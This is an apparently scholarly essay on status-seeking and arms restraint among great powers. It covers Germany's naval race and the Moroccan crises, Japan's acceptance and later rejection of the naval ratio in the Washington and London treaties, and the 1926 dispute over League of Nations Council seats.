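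In the traditional account, Tirpitz's laws alarmed Britain almost at once, but Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024) note that historians now dispute this. According to the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, German capabilities became central to British naval planning only after the further German bills of 1906 and 1908, Japan's destruction of Russian sea power and the diplomatic realignments of 1904 to 1907. A public scare in 1909 then led to a huge British building programme. Some historians have doubted that the two navies were racing each other, but Defence in Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) argues that they were, with each side building battleships to secure naval supremacy.

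### Morocco and the seat at Algeciras

In 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes in the Entente Cordiale, which left Morocco to French influence. Neither consulted Germany. In March 1905 Wilhelm landed at Tangier and announced that he would uphold Moroccan sovereignty, and his government demanded an international conference. France agreed, and its foreign minister lost his post over the affair. The conference met at Algeciras in Spain from January to April 1906.

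Germany got the conference on Morocco it had asked for but lost the argument there, with Austria-Hungary almost its only reliable supporter. The final act affirmed Moroccan independence and equal commercial access, but gave France and Spain control over the police in the ports. Because Germany could force a meeting but not decide its outcome, its seat was closer to an honorific role than to a reserved right.

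In 1911 French troops occupied Fez, the Moroccan capital. Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir and demanded the French Congo as compensation. Britain backed France, and in November Germany accepted a French protectorate over Morocco in return for part of the territory it had asked for.

Renshon reads both crises as bargaining over rank. In the round table by Levy and colleagues, Joslyn Barnhart sets out his argument that Germany had no interest in acquiring Morocco and was obstinate at Algeciras to make other states take account of it. The naval build-up was likewise meant to coerce Britain into conceding status. Renshon judges that Germany got what it wanted from the crises, a seat at the table and a chance to press others to treat it as a world power.

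Germany's seat at the Algeciras conference in 1906 did not calm it down, although it should have if Germany mainly wanted recognition. The Reichstag passed another navy bill within weeks of the conference and a further one in 1908, and Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in 1911. One explanation is that a single conference, at which Germany was outnumbered, did not amount to recognition as a world power. Another is that German leaders had learned from earlier success to use threats again. Both fit the evidence. The first implies that Britain and France should have offered Germany more recognition, while the second implies that they should have offered nothing under pressure.

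Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official, held the second view. Classics of Strategy describes the 1905 crisis as a seminal example in Crowe's thinking about Germany. In a memorandum of January 1907, he compared earlier British concessions to payments to a blackmailer, which bring a short peace and invite the next demand. He did not consider whether the concessions had failed because they were too small, or because Britain made them so grudgingly that they conveyed no respect.

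*Just Desserts in the Desert* (2023), a chapter on the two Moroccan crises, argues instead that Germany wanted fair treatment more than status. It argues that a pure status-seeker would demand exclusive privileges. In 1905 Germany asked for no special advantages, only for a conference on the rights of Western countries in general. In 1911 it objected that France was expanding its influence in Morocco without offering Germany the compensation it had offered others. The chapter also reports two survey experiments in present-day Russia, another suspected status-seeker. Respondents preferred an organisation that admitted Russia and other deserving countries to a more exclusive one, and were somewhat willing to leave Russia out when fairness required it.

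The Russian surveys are weak evidence about ministers in Berlin a century earlier, and the modest request of 1905 had a tactical use, since German officials hoped that challenging the agreement on Morocco would break up the new friendship between Britain and France. The distinction between seeking rank and seeking fairness is still useful, because a government that seeks rank may be content with a visible honour, whereas one that seeks fairness will compare its terms with everyone else's and may be further offended by a grand title with inferior terms.

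### Murray's theory and the American comparison

Murray compares Germany with the United States to explain why German ambitions met so much resistance. The United States was building battleships in the same years and, by a figure she credits to the political scientist Dale Copeland, took seven or eight times as much territory as Germany, yet Britain accommodated it. Murray attributes the difference to Anglo-Saxonism, a popular belief in a shared racial and cultural identity, which British and American diplomats began to invoke during a dispute over Venezuela in 1895. She argues that seeing themselves as one community allowed the two sides to negotiate over their interests, whereas there was never space to negotiate with Germany over its battleships.

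Geography is a simpler explanation. German battleships were based a short voyage from the English coast, and Britain depended on food brought by sea. The American fleet was an ocean away, and Britain could yield to it in the Caribbean without endangering itself. Murray is right that Britain and the United States had quarrelled often enough for distance alone not to guarantee peace. But her claim about negotiation is too strong, because British and German officials discussed naval limits repeatedly between 1908 and 1912, though without reaching an agreement.

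Murray's theory also gives less support to substitution than it first appears to. In her account, recognition makes a rising state's power legitimate, so an established power that grants it accepts that the newcomer is entitled to its battleships. Had Britain recognised Germany in this sense, it would have stopped treating the fleet as a threat, and Germany would have had no reason to scrap it. Murray's remedy might prevent a war, but only by accepting Germany's military capability, not by replacing it.

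### The Haldane mission

By 1912 both governments were looking for a way to reduce the tension. The Hamburg shipping magnate Albert Ballin and the London banker Ernest Cassel helped arrange a visit to Berlin by Richard Haldane, the British secretary of state for war. Haldane arrived in February and met the Kaiser, Tirpitz and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg.

In the talks, according to the encyclopedia entry *Haldane Mission*, Britain wanted Germany to slow its naval building, and Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future war. Britain was also willing to discuss colonial concessions in Africa. Germany had a new navy bill ready, and its negotiators offered at most to delay some of the ships, provided a political agreement came first.

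The two sides spent weeks on the wording of that agreement. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality if others forced a war on Germany. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, would promise only that Britain would make no unprovoked attack on Germany and join no aggressive combination against it. The difference mattered because almost any government can claim that a war was forced on it. If Germany fought France on that pretext, the German wording would have kept Britain out, and Haldane had told his hosts that Britain would not stand aside and see France crushed. Neither side conceded enough to reach an agreement, and the Reichstag passed the navy bill.

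The Anglo-German talks of 1912 came closer than any other episode in these fifteen years to a trade of concessions for restraint in arms, and rank played little part in them. Germany asked for a promise of British neutrality, which would have changed who fought whom in a European war. A state mainly worried about its standing might have accepted the colonies, a gain visible to everyone, along with Grey's friendly declaration. Germany's insistence on neutrality suggests that by 1912 its government cared more about keeping Britain from siding with France and Russia than about its standing. However, no British minister offered to accept Germany as an equal at sea, so the talks do not show how Berlin would have answered such an offer.

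### Levy's objection

In his introduction to the round table, Levy writes that Germany, finding in 1911 and 1912 that it could not seriously challenge Britain at sea, unilaterally gave up the costly naval race, shifted resources back to the army and achieved a temporary détente with Britain. This is hard to reconcile with any reading of Germany as a state driven by status. Levy accepts that status may have motivated Weltpolitik, but concludes that the period can illustrate a great power "unwilling to fight for status".

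He slightly overstates the change. Tirpitz exploited public anger over the Moroccan settlement to win the navy law of 1912, which added three battleships to the plan. That anger gives some support to the view that states denied recognition demand more. But the army received larger increases than the navy in 1912 and 1913, and Germany stopped trying to match the pace of British construction. This naval cutback followed the most public rebuff of the period, which is the opposite of what a theory that denied status drives the pursuit of arms would predict.

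If Britain had given Germany some grand title in 1911, the same naval cutback would have followed within months and would now look like the result of recognition. Few historians would have asked whether the army's budget explained it.

Domestic politics complicates the motives further. Press lists naval bases, prestige, social integration and the popularity of a shaky government among the aims of Weltpolitik. That government was struggling to hold back socialism and parliamentary rule, and a fleet could rally voters whether or not foreigners admired it. Historians also disagree about how much Wilhelm's personal vanity mattered. Kathleen Powers, in the same round table, thinks Renshon should have included the Kaiser's desire for personal glory in his theory, since status may matter most when leaders preoccupied with hierarchy are in charge. That would be a problem for a government hoping to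 placate such a state, because a treaty or a council seat outlasts the ruler whose vanity it flattered.

### The five questions

1. *What did the state want?* Before anyone offered it anything, Germany wanted Britain and France to consult it as a world power. It also wanted trade, naval bases and a fleet that Britain would fear to attack, and its leaders seldom ranked these aims.

2. *What did other states offer it?* They conceded a seat at one conference, part of the French Congo and, in 1912, talks about Africa with a limited pledge of non-aggression. None of these gave Germany a lasting role or a reserved right.

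3. *What capability did it forgo?* It gave up nothing in exchange for recognition. Germany had the money, the shipyards and a programme written into law, so it could have made a real sacrifice. The eventual slowdown at sea came without recognition as Britain's equal.

4. *How long did the bargain last?* There was no bargain over arms to time. The Algeciras settlement survived for five years, during which Germany went on enlarging its fleet.

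5. *What else explains the result?* The cost of matching British shipbuilding and the needs of a land war explain the cutback well. Fear of encirclement, commercial interests and party politics explain much of the build-up, although they account less easily for a crisis over Morocco, a country that, on Renshon's reading, Germany did not want.

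## Japan's great-power seat and its smaller navy, 1919–1936

In February 1922 Japan signed a treaty that held its battle fleet to three-fifths of the size of the American one, although it had a large building programme under way. Britain and Germany had never agreed on limits to their fleets before 1914. The head of Japan's delegation defended the terms partly as a way to improve the empire's international position. Few great powers have come so close to accepting recognition in exchange for limiting their arms. Japan stayed within the treaty until the end of 1936, and scholars disagree about why it accepted the limits and why it later abandoned them.

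### A permanent seat and two refusals

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919. Its members promised to respect one another's independence and settle disputes peacefully. Japan had fought on the winning side and received a permanent seat on the League's Council, as did Britain, France and Italy. The United States never joined. The Council normally needed unanimity, so even members with short terms could block a decision. The permanent members' privilege was that they never had to stand for election, and other states wanted it enough to quarrel over it in 1926. As Costlow (2022) notes in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, Japan also gained former German islands in the Pacific to administer, so the settlement brought it territory as well as honour.

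Japan's delegates also asked for a clause on racial equality in the League's founding treaty, the Covenant. Australia and the United States believed the clause was meant to open their countries to Japanese immigrants, and Britain opposed it partly at Australia's urging. President Woodrow Wilson then ruled that it needed unanimous support, which ensured its defeat. Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, reports that Wilson wanted to avoid isolating Britain and to make sure the League survived. Makino Nobuaki, one of the Japanese delegates, warned that "pride is one of the most forceful and sometimes uncontrollable causes of human action".

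The historian Naoko Shimazu, whom Oh follows, thinks Japan proposed the racial equality clause almost entirely because it felt insecure towards Britain and the United States, although the clause sounds like a demand for justice among peoples. Japan's contempt for Koreans and Chinese supports her reading. If she is right, Japanese leaders did not much object to nations being ranked and wanted a secure place in the top rank. The Council seat gave them that place, but the defeat of the clause left them afraid that the other great powers saw Japan as an inferior member.

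The second refusal came from the US Congress. Under an informal "Gentlemen's Agreement" of 1908, Japan restricted emigration to the United States, and in return the Americans did not exclude Japanese immigrants by law, as they had excluded the Chinese. In 1922 the US Supreme Court ruled that Japanese immigrants could not become citizens. In 1924 Congress barred all immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship, and Japan lost the mark of respect it had received in return for restricting emigration.

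### Three-fifths of a fleet

At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, held between the two refusals, five states signed the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), which set ceilings on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

| State | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
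| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan's ceilings were 60 per cent of the American ones in both classes. Its navy had insisted on 70 per cent because planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. At 70 per cent, Japan would have had 367,500 tons, and the Americans' 525,000 would have been only 43 per cent more. With Japan held to 315,000 tons, the American margin was 67 per cent. The disputed 52,500 tons equalled one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed, and by the navy's own rule that tonnage decided whether an American attack could succeed.

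Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, accepted 60 per cent but wanted something in return, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. He obtained a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, nor Britain its base in Hong Kong. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa and several of its own island groups. The U.S. Naval Institute judges that the freeze improved Japan's chances of victory because the three fleets could not easily reach one another.

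An American fleet in Japanese waters would therefore have fought thousands of miles from a well-equipped dockyard, and probably not at full strength. If two of the largest battleships were under repair or in the Atlantic, the Americans would have had 455,000 tons, a margin of 44 per cent over Japan's 315,000. The 70 per cent ratio would have given them almost the same margin on paper. The freeze could thus have been worth as much to Japan as the extra tonnage it had failed to get.

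Japan's position under the treaty can also be compared with its likely position in an unlimited naval race. Kato remarked in December 1921 that Japan was having the greatest financial difficulty completing its own building programme and could not cope with further American expansion. If the United States had gone on to build a million tons and Japan 450,000, Japan would have had a bigger fleet than the treaty allowed but a much worse relative position, with the American fleet 122 per cent larger than its own. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* likewise credits Kato with seeing that mutual limits would shrink the fleet that most threatened Japan.

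Even so, the treaty obliged Japan to abandon most of its "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight large cruisers, all less than eight years old. Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, but in exchange it let the Americans finish two more ships and the British build two. It also lost its alliance with Britain and got a looser four-power agreement in its place. Armaments fell from 47.8 per cent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930.

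The Japanese navy shifted some of its effort to ships that the Washington Naval Treaty did not cover and to improving the quality of those it did. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. It also let each signatory convert two condemned hulls into large carriers, and Japan's two conversions, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Mukherjee's explanation

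The political scientist Rohan Mukherjee has a theory of why a state would accept such terms. He argues that rising powers want the established great powers to treat them as equals, and will sacrifice some material interests for this if the institution they are joining deserves it. They judge the institution by its openness and its procedural fairness. In LSE's *Q and A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), he defines openness as how easily newcomers can become leaders of an institution. The International Monetary Fund is fairly open because its votes follow economic weight, and the United Nations Security Council is closed because its vetoes do not. Procedural fairness is how unbiased an institution is between the rising power and the great powers. Combining the two judgments gives four possible policies.

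| | Fair procedures | Unfair procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new leaders | Cooperate | Try to rewrite the rules |
| Closed to new leaders | Try to widen the criteria for leadership | Challenge the institution |

Japan negotiated at the Washington Conference as one of the "Big Three" with Britain and the United States. Mukherjee (2022), in *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period*, finds that it accepted restraint to keep its access to the great-power club. The conduct of the talks also mattered. Participants in a Carnegie Endowment discussion of his book (2022) stressed that the Americans offered to scrap far more tonnage than they asked Japan to scrap. Japanese delegates reported home that the Americans were "surprisingly friendly" compared with the confrontation at Paris, and had tried not to hurt Japanese feelings or honour.

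Kato Tomosaburo's defence of the treaty also supports Mukherjee. His main opponent, Admiral Kato Kanji, called the American proposal outrageous. Tomosaburo, also an admiral, conceded that this view was quite proper if one considered naval defence alone, but thought it more important for Japan's security to improve its international position and cooperate with the United States and Britain. He was defending a trade of ships for standing, although he saw that standing as a form of security.

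Mukherjee argues that Japan accepted the treaty for status, because a state pursuing its material interests would have resisted limits on warships while facing a growing American threat in the western Pacific. This understates the material case for the treaty. A poorer state can gain from a ceiling that also binds a richer rival, and Japan received the freeze on bases as well. Kato Tomosaburo also observed that only the United States could supply Japan with a loan. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), which records American naval opinion, attributes Japan's attendance to fear of diplomatic isolation and the ruinous cost of its navy. Since both status and money gave Japan reason to accept the treaty, the case supports Mukherjee's theory less strongly than if the treaty had harmed Japan.

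In a review of Mukherjee's *Ascending Order*, Oates (2023) raises a different doubt. He observes that the rising powers in all three of the book's historical cases also objected to principles they found unjust, such as racial discrimination, and that they may seek justice as much as status. If so, a fair share of seats would not be enough. For Japan, Shimazu's reading of the 1919 clause counts against Oates's view, but resentment of the 1924 law was widespread among ordinary Japanese, who had no seat to defend.

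### London, 1930

The 1927 Geneva conference on smaller warships failed, mainly because the British and Americans disagreed. Japan's delegates had treated 70 per cent as a criterion for negotiation rather than a strict requirement. In September 1928 a navy research committee reported the majority opinion that the Washington system had benefited Japan.

In the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed at London in April 1930, the three main naval powers extended limits to smaller classes of warship. They also agreed to lay down no new capital ships from 1931 to 1936 and to dispose of some they already had. A compromise between Matsudaira Tsuneo for Japan and Senator David Reed for the United States gave Japan about 69 per cent of American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines together, with parity in submarines but only about 60 per cent in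 the heaviest cruisers. Oh describes Japan's ratio as rising from 60 to 69 per cent between the two treaties. Those figures cover different ships, and the battleship ratio did not change, but Japan had come within a point of the 70 per cent its navy had once called essential.

The Japanese public was delighted with the London Naval Treaty. In June 1930 a crowd at Tokyo Station greeted the returning negotiators as heroes, and the press dismissed naval officers' objections as special pleading. This followed the defeat of Japan's proposed racial equality clause at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919 and the American immigration law of 1924, which excluded Japanese immigrants.

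### How a badge became an insult

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan 315,000 tons of capital ships, making it the third naval power in the world, ahead of France and Italy at 175,000 tons each. Supporters of the treaty could present this as proof of great-power rank, since it placed Japan with the Western powers and well above the rest of Asia. Those who compared Japan with the United States saw its allowance, three-fifths of the American one, as written confirmation of inferior status.

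Kato Kanji held the latter view throughout. He believed that sovereignty entailed a right to an equal navy and that the real issue in the ratio was national prestige. His was a minority opinion in 1922, but The Japan Society notes that the failure to win 70 per cent alienated a large section of the navy. Kato Tomosaburo, who had the authority to overrule such officers, died in 1923. The Naval General Staff, which wanted a large fleet, then clashed with the Navy Ministry, which favoured keeping the treaties. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace this growing opposition through the 1920s to a violent collision over the London treaty.

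*Return to great power competition* (2022) recounts how journalists close to each naval faction had argued its case in public since the Washington Conference, but after 1930 the navy lost control of the debate. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had tied naval limits to spending cuts and a return to the gold standard, just as the Great Depression began. A nationalist shot him at Tokyo Station in November 1930, five months after the crowd there had cheered the negotiators. The slump of 1930–31 ruined many families, and voters who blamed the government's economic policy also turned against its diplomacy.

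In September 1931 army officers seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, without their government's approval. In May 1932 young naval officers and army cadets murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, and their light sentences showed how much sympathy there was for them. Navy Minister Osumi Mineo forced out moderate senior officers in 1933 and 1934, and told an American reporter that Japan would demand a new naval ratio.

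In February 1933 the Assembly of the League of Nations refused to recognise the state that Japan had set up in Manchuria, and the Japanese delegation walked out. Japan gave formal notice of withdrawal in March. It held a permanent Council seat, an honour of a kind that Germany had lacked before 1914, but the seat had not stopped the army from seizing Manchuria, and the government gave it up to keep the territory.

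Japan next abandoned the naval treaty, seeking instead a "common upper limit", the same maximum for itself, Britain and the United States. The navy's own rule had held that 70 per cent of American strength was enough for defence, so the case for parity had to rest on honour, ambition or both. *Full Security*, a newspaper report from the end of 1934, gives the American position as equality in security, not in armaments. The United States had two oceans to defend and Japan one, so equal fleets would have made Japan dominant in its own waters.

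As ambassador in London, Matsudaira, who had negotiated the compromise of 1930, now argued for parity. He blamed Japanese hostility to the ratio on the 1924 immigration law, which he said the Japanese saw "reflected in the inferior naval ratio". President Franklin Roosevelt called this explanation a smoke screen. Matsudaira also ruled out an agreement under which Japan would accept a common maximum but promise to build less, because the public would see it as the old ratio in disguise.

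That refusal suggests that Tokyo wanted more than prestige. A common maximum with a private understanding about actual building would have given Japan the symbol of equality without changing the balance of ships. In *Japan Withdraws*, a press report from January 1936, a Japanese spokesman denied any wish to build up to the British level, but his government would not bind itself by treaty to stay below it.

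On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito described his government's basic policy as the "discontinuance of the ratio system" and denied any plan for naval aggrandisement. The second London conference opened in December 1935, and the Japanese delegation withdrew on 15 January 1936 because the other powers would not concede parity. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship far above the Washington treaty's 35,000-ton limit.

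### Blocked status against its rivals

For Japan, the glass ceiling in Steven Ward's theory was race, which it could not change by building ships or signing treaties. In Anne Clunan's account of his argument, in the round table by Wohlforth and colleagues, the belief that a state's rise is blocked can change policy in three ways. Leaders may lose faith in the existing order, keep their faith but give way to hardliners to stay in office, or be replaced by hardliners. Japan in the early 1930s offers some support for each. Mukherjee finds that the 1924 law convinced many moderates that the West would never accept Japan as an equal. Matsudaira changed his language as the politics changed around him, and assassins and Osumi's purge removed others.

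The timing of events is awkward for Ward's argument. Oh points out that the two clearest racial humiliations fell in 1919 and 1924, yet Japan signed the Washington treaty after the first and the London treaty after the second. Shidehara Kijuro, who became foreign minister in 1924, thought further protest over that year's immigration law would inflame both publics without changing American minds. In February 1923, before the law existed, the navy had already based its plans on an eventual war with the United States, though its reasons included anti-Japanese agitation in California. Ward accepts that the Depression and the invasion of Manchuria arose mostly from causes other than status.

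Oh makes the same criticism of Mukherjee, who holds that the 1924 law made the Washington system look closed and unfair. Oh argues that the system was about as open and fair in 1930 as in 1922, and that Japan kept cooperating. Oh instead proposes that civilian and naval leaders agreed to trade military strength for standing, and that the agreement survived the insults and collapsed only when the Depression discredited everything these leaders had promised.

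This explanation fits the dates best, but it has weaknesses. Explaining restraint by a consensus for restraint among leaders is close to circular, and the Naval General Staff was never really part of that consensus. The Depression alone also does little to explain why angry voters would demand battleships, which Japan could afford even less than before. They needed a reason to blame the treaty as well, and the immigration law and the naval ratio gave them one. These humiliations may therefore have mattered in the 1930s although they had changed little in the 1920s. On this reading, the hardliners made the arguments Ward describes, but people began to listen to them when Oh says they did.

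Kanti Bajpai's objection that status is difficult to separate from security and welfare is harder to answer, and Ward concedes that he cannot say how much weight each motive deserves. Bajpai adds that the book cites fewer than twenty primary sources across all its cases, which is few for a theory about what people felt. The army officers who took Manchuria wanted land and resources, and once Japan had begun to conquer parts of China, it had a clear military reason to want a fleet that could keep the Americans away. It gained another in 1934, when Congress authorised a navy at full treaty strength after letting the American fleet fall short for years. The ratio was about to put Japan at a greater disadvantage than before.

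### The five questions

1. *What did the state want?* Japan's civilian leaders wanted a secure place among the leading powers, on equal terms with the Western ones. Its navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength and supremacy in East Asia. These aims dated from before the Washington offer, and different people held them.

2. *What did other states offer it?* They gave it a permanent Council seat, islands to administer, third place at sea and courteous treatment in Washington. They also froze their own bases in the western Pacific, which was a military concession. They refused it a statement of racial equality and, in the American case, equal treatment of its emigrants.

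3. *What capability did it forgo?* It gave up most of a battle fleet that it had begun to build. Substitution therefore has a better claim here than in the German case, though Japan might not have been able to pay for the whole fleet, and some of the money and hulls went into carriers.

4. *How long did the bargain last?* The limits held from 1922 to the end of 1936, and willing support for them lasted until about 1931. The honour ended before the restraint did, since Japan announced its departure from the League in 1933 and kept to the naval treaties for more than three years afterwards.

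5. *What else explains the result?* Shortage of money, dependence on American loans and the freeze on bases would probably have led a prudent Japanese government to accept something like the Washington terms without any honours. The Depression, the army's conquests and American rearmament explain much of the breach. Recognition probably made the lower ratio easier to defend at home for about a decade.

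## The League of Nations Council seats of 1926

Japan never had to argue for its permanent seat on the Council of the League of Nations. In March 1926, Germany, Poland, Spain and Brazil were all seeking permanent seats. Germany got one that September. The League created a lesser type of seat for the other three. Poland accepted this, Spain rejected it but took it up two years later, and Brazil refused it for good.

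### What a permanent seat added

Any Council member could block most decisions, so a permanent seat only spared its holder from elections in the Assembly, where all member states voted, and publicly marked it as a great power. In a handbook on the Council, the League of Nations (1938) defended permanent seats, arguing that their holders had large populations, "a high level of civilisation" and great political strength, and would carry the heaviest burden in a crisis.

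The Council had to invite a state without a seat to sit as a member whenever a matter specially affected that state's interests. A permanent seat was therefore mostly an honour, at least for a state that could count on re-election. Brazil and Spain had been on the Council since 1920, and the Assembly had re-elected them every year. But many members wanted rotation, and in 1921 the Assembly voted for an amendment that would let it set the election rules. Breda dos Santos (2003), in *Diplomacia e fiasco. Repensando a participação brasileira na Liga das Nações*, recounts how Spain withheld its ratification for years to press for a permanent seat.

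### Four claimants

Germany had been outside the League since its foundation, and many Germans called the League the "league of enemies". In 1924 the German government asked the Council's members whether it could expect a permanent seat if it joined, since the German public would not have tolerated membership without one. In the Locarno agreements of October 1925, Germany accepted its western borders, and the other powers agreed that it would enter the League as a great power, with a permanent seat. The agreements left open whether any other state would receive a seat at the same time.

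Locarno gave Poland no comparable guarantee of its border with Germany. According to Breda dos Santos, Poles expected Germany to use the League to reopen the questions of Danzig, the Polish Corridor (which separated East Prussia from the rest of Germany) and the German minority in Poland. They also feared that Germany, once on the Council, would veto Poland's entry. They therefore demanded that Poland receive a permanent seat when Germany did.

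Spain relied on British goodwill. The Spectator reported that the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, traced Britain's general support for Spain to a proposal made four years earlier under Lloyd George.

In a memorandum of July 1925, Brazil's government pointed out that Germany's entry would give Europe four permanent members and the Americas none, since the United States had never taken up its place. It proposed that Brazil hold the American seat until the United States joined. Chamberlain had already told the Brazilian ambassador that every elected member of the Council was asking for a permanent seat.

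Brazil also blocked a British proposal of 1921 to add Spain alone as a permanent member, according to research quoted in Szilágyi's *Brasil y la Sociedad de Naciones* (2024). President Epitácio Pessoa instructed his delegate to oppose it because accepting Spain and rejecting Brazil would slight the country, and the delegate's single vote was enough to defeat it. Brazil already sat on the Council and would have kept its vote whatever happened to Spain, but it used that vote, a real power, to stop Spain from rising above it.

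Breda dos Santos notes that Brazilian historians almost all explain the later campaign by the troubles of Artur Bernardes, who became president in 1922 and faced serious unrest. Success abroad might have distracted the opposition, and newspapers friendly to the government printed Brazilian speeches at Geneva in full. She thinks this explanation exaggerates Brazil's responsibility for the crisis and neglects European diplomacy and the League's failure to settle its election rules. Research quoted by Szilágyi supports her on the origin of the bid, since Brazil's delegate Domício da Gama recommended in 1922 that Brazil seek a permanent seat, when he saw that the elected one might not last.

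### The veto of March 1926

The Assembly met on 8 March to admit Germany, which refused to join if any other state received a permanent seat at the same time. According to an Irish diplomatic letter in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, Spain and Brazil would accept a permanent seat for Germany, but not for any other state unless they received one too. Time reported that both had told their representatives to veto even Germany's seat if they did not get their own.

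After more than a week of private bargaining, Sweden and Czechoslovakia offered to give up their elected seats so that the Assembly could choose Poland and another state. This satisfied Germany and Poland. Brazil's president, Bernardes, had summed up his policy as "to win or not to lose". On 17 March Brazil applied for a permanent seat, and its delegate, Afrânio de Mello Franco, declared that he would vote against giving one to Germany. The Assembly adjourned without admitting Germany.

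*Brazil and the league council crisis of 1926* (2007) argues that Brazil had pursued its own agenda at Geneva for years, although many people assumed that another government was behind its actions. Brazil claimed to speak for a continent, but Szilágyi records that the other Latin American members did not support its bid.

### A seat between two ranks

The Council appointed a committee of fifteen states, including Germany and Poland, to redesign its membership. Lord Cecil, the British representative, explained the scheme to the House of Lords in June (Hansard 1926). Elected members would serve for three years, and Cecil wanted two places a year to go to new members, which required six seats. The committee added three more for states that could stand for immediate re-election, because with only two such seats Europe would get either both or just one. His listeners would have understood that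 Europe meant Poland and Spain, and that the third seat was for Latin America.

| Kind of seat | Term | Return to the Council | Could the Assembly remove the holder by a new election? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Unlimited | Not needed | No |
| Renewable | Three years | At once, if two-thirds of the votes cast approved a written request and the state then won the election | Yes, by a two-thirds vote |
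| Ordinary | Three years | After a gap of three years | Yes, by a two-thirds vote |

People called the renewable seats "semi-permanent", though the rules did not use the word. Their holders had the same vote as permanent members such as Britain. But The Spectator (1926) remarked that the power to elect a completely new set of non-permanent members was a safeguard against another obstruction like Brazil's. An elected member that used its veto too freely now risked losing its seat, a danger that permanent members did not face. The reform thus made a permanent seat more of a privilege than before the quarrel.

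### Three responses

Poland accepted the new seat. In September 1926 the Assembly elected it for three years and declared it eligible for re-election, a declaration the Assembly repeated in 1929, 1932 and 1935. The compromise raised Poland's standing because it had never sat on the Council before. Spain and Brazil had sat there for more than six years, so the same seat offered them only what they already had and confirmed in writing that they ranked below Germany.

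In June, without waiting for September, Brazil gave up its elected seat and announced that it would leave the League. *Germany and League*, a New Zealand Herald report of July 1926, quotes Brazil's complaint that the doctrine reserving permanent seats for great powers had appeared only "at the eleventh hour". In Mukherjee's terms, Brazil regarded the Council as closed and its procedures as unfair, and he expects a rising power in that position to challenge the institution.

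In September, Spain gave notice that it was leaving the League. According to the press report *Spain Quits League*, its note reproached the League for disregarding the country's prestige and its importance as the mother country of twenty nations. Spain also wanted to add Tangier, the internationally governed city at the tip of Morocco, to its Moroccan zone. The Evening Post's *At Geneva* (1926) carried a report that Spain would forgo the permanent seat if Britain and France gave way on Tangier. According to another cable report, *League of Nations*, the Spanish government said the link between the two demands was a coincidence, and France replied that the Act of Algeciras prescribed an international regime for the city. If the Evening Post's report was accurate, Spain was willing to give up an honour for territory, whereas offers of recognition are supposed to persuade states to accept honours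 instead of territory.

Withdrawal took effect only after two years. In March 1928 the Council wrote to Spain and Brazil asking them to stay. Spain agreed, although nobody offered it a permanent seat. It gained a larger part in policing Tangier that year, and in September the Assembly let it return to the Council on renewable terms. Brazil refused, and Time reported that President Washington Luís thought the League was becoming sectional.

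Domestic politics explains less of this difference than one might expect. Spain left and came back under the same dictator, Miguel Primo de Rivera, even though the Dominion's *League of Nations* (1926) had described his position as unstable and largely dependent on success over Tangier. Brazil's new president, who took office in November 1926, could have blamed Bernardes for the quarrel and rejoined the League, but he confirmed the withdrawal.

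Reference groups explain more of the difference between Poland and Brazil. Poland measured its position against Germany's, and a renewable seat gave it a place on the Council with an equal vote. Brazil measured itself against the great powers and Spain, and wanted to stand above the rest of Latin America. Yet Cecil told the Lords that the Latin American states would largely decide whether one of their three seats should be renewable. The great powers could create such a seat, but Brazil would have needed its neighbours' support every three years to keep it. *Tensions between Brazilian and Latin American diplomacy in the League of Nations* (2018) treats friction with those neighbours as one reason Brazil pursued the permanent seat so hard.

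Security probably mattered most. Poland had a border that Germany would not accept, and the League supervised both Danzig and the treatment of Poland's minorities, so staying away would have been reckless. Breda dos Santos observes that Latin American members had no vital interests to defend at Geneva, and Brazil's main trading partner, the United States, did not belong to the League. Spain's security interest in attending fell between the two, since it had to deal with Britain and France over Morocco whether or not it attended. Because there are only three states, and the three explanations predict much the same behaviour, nobody can say how Brazil would have behaved with a hostile great power on its border.

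### Germany with the full honour

On 8 September 1926 the Assembly unanimously admitted Germany and approved its permanent seat. Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister, had never regarded the seat as sufficient. In a private letter to the former crown prince a year earlier, he had listed his aims as a tolerable reparations settlement, the protection of Germans living abroad and the revision of the eastern borders. The honour improved the diplomatic atmosphere, and material concessions followed. Allied military inspectors left Germany in early 1927, and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule.

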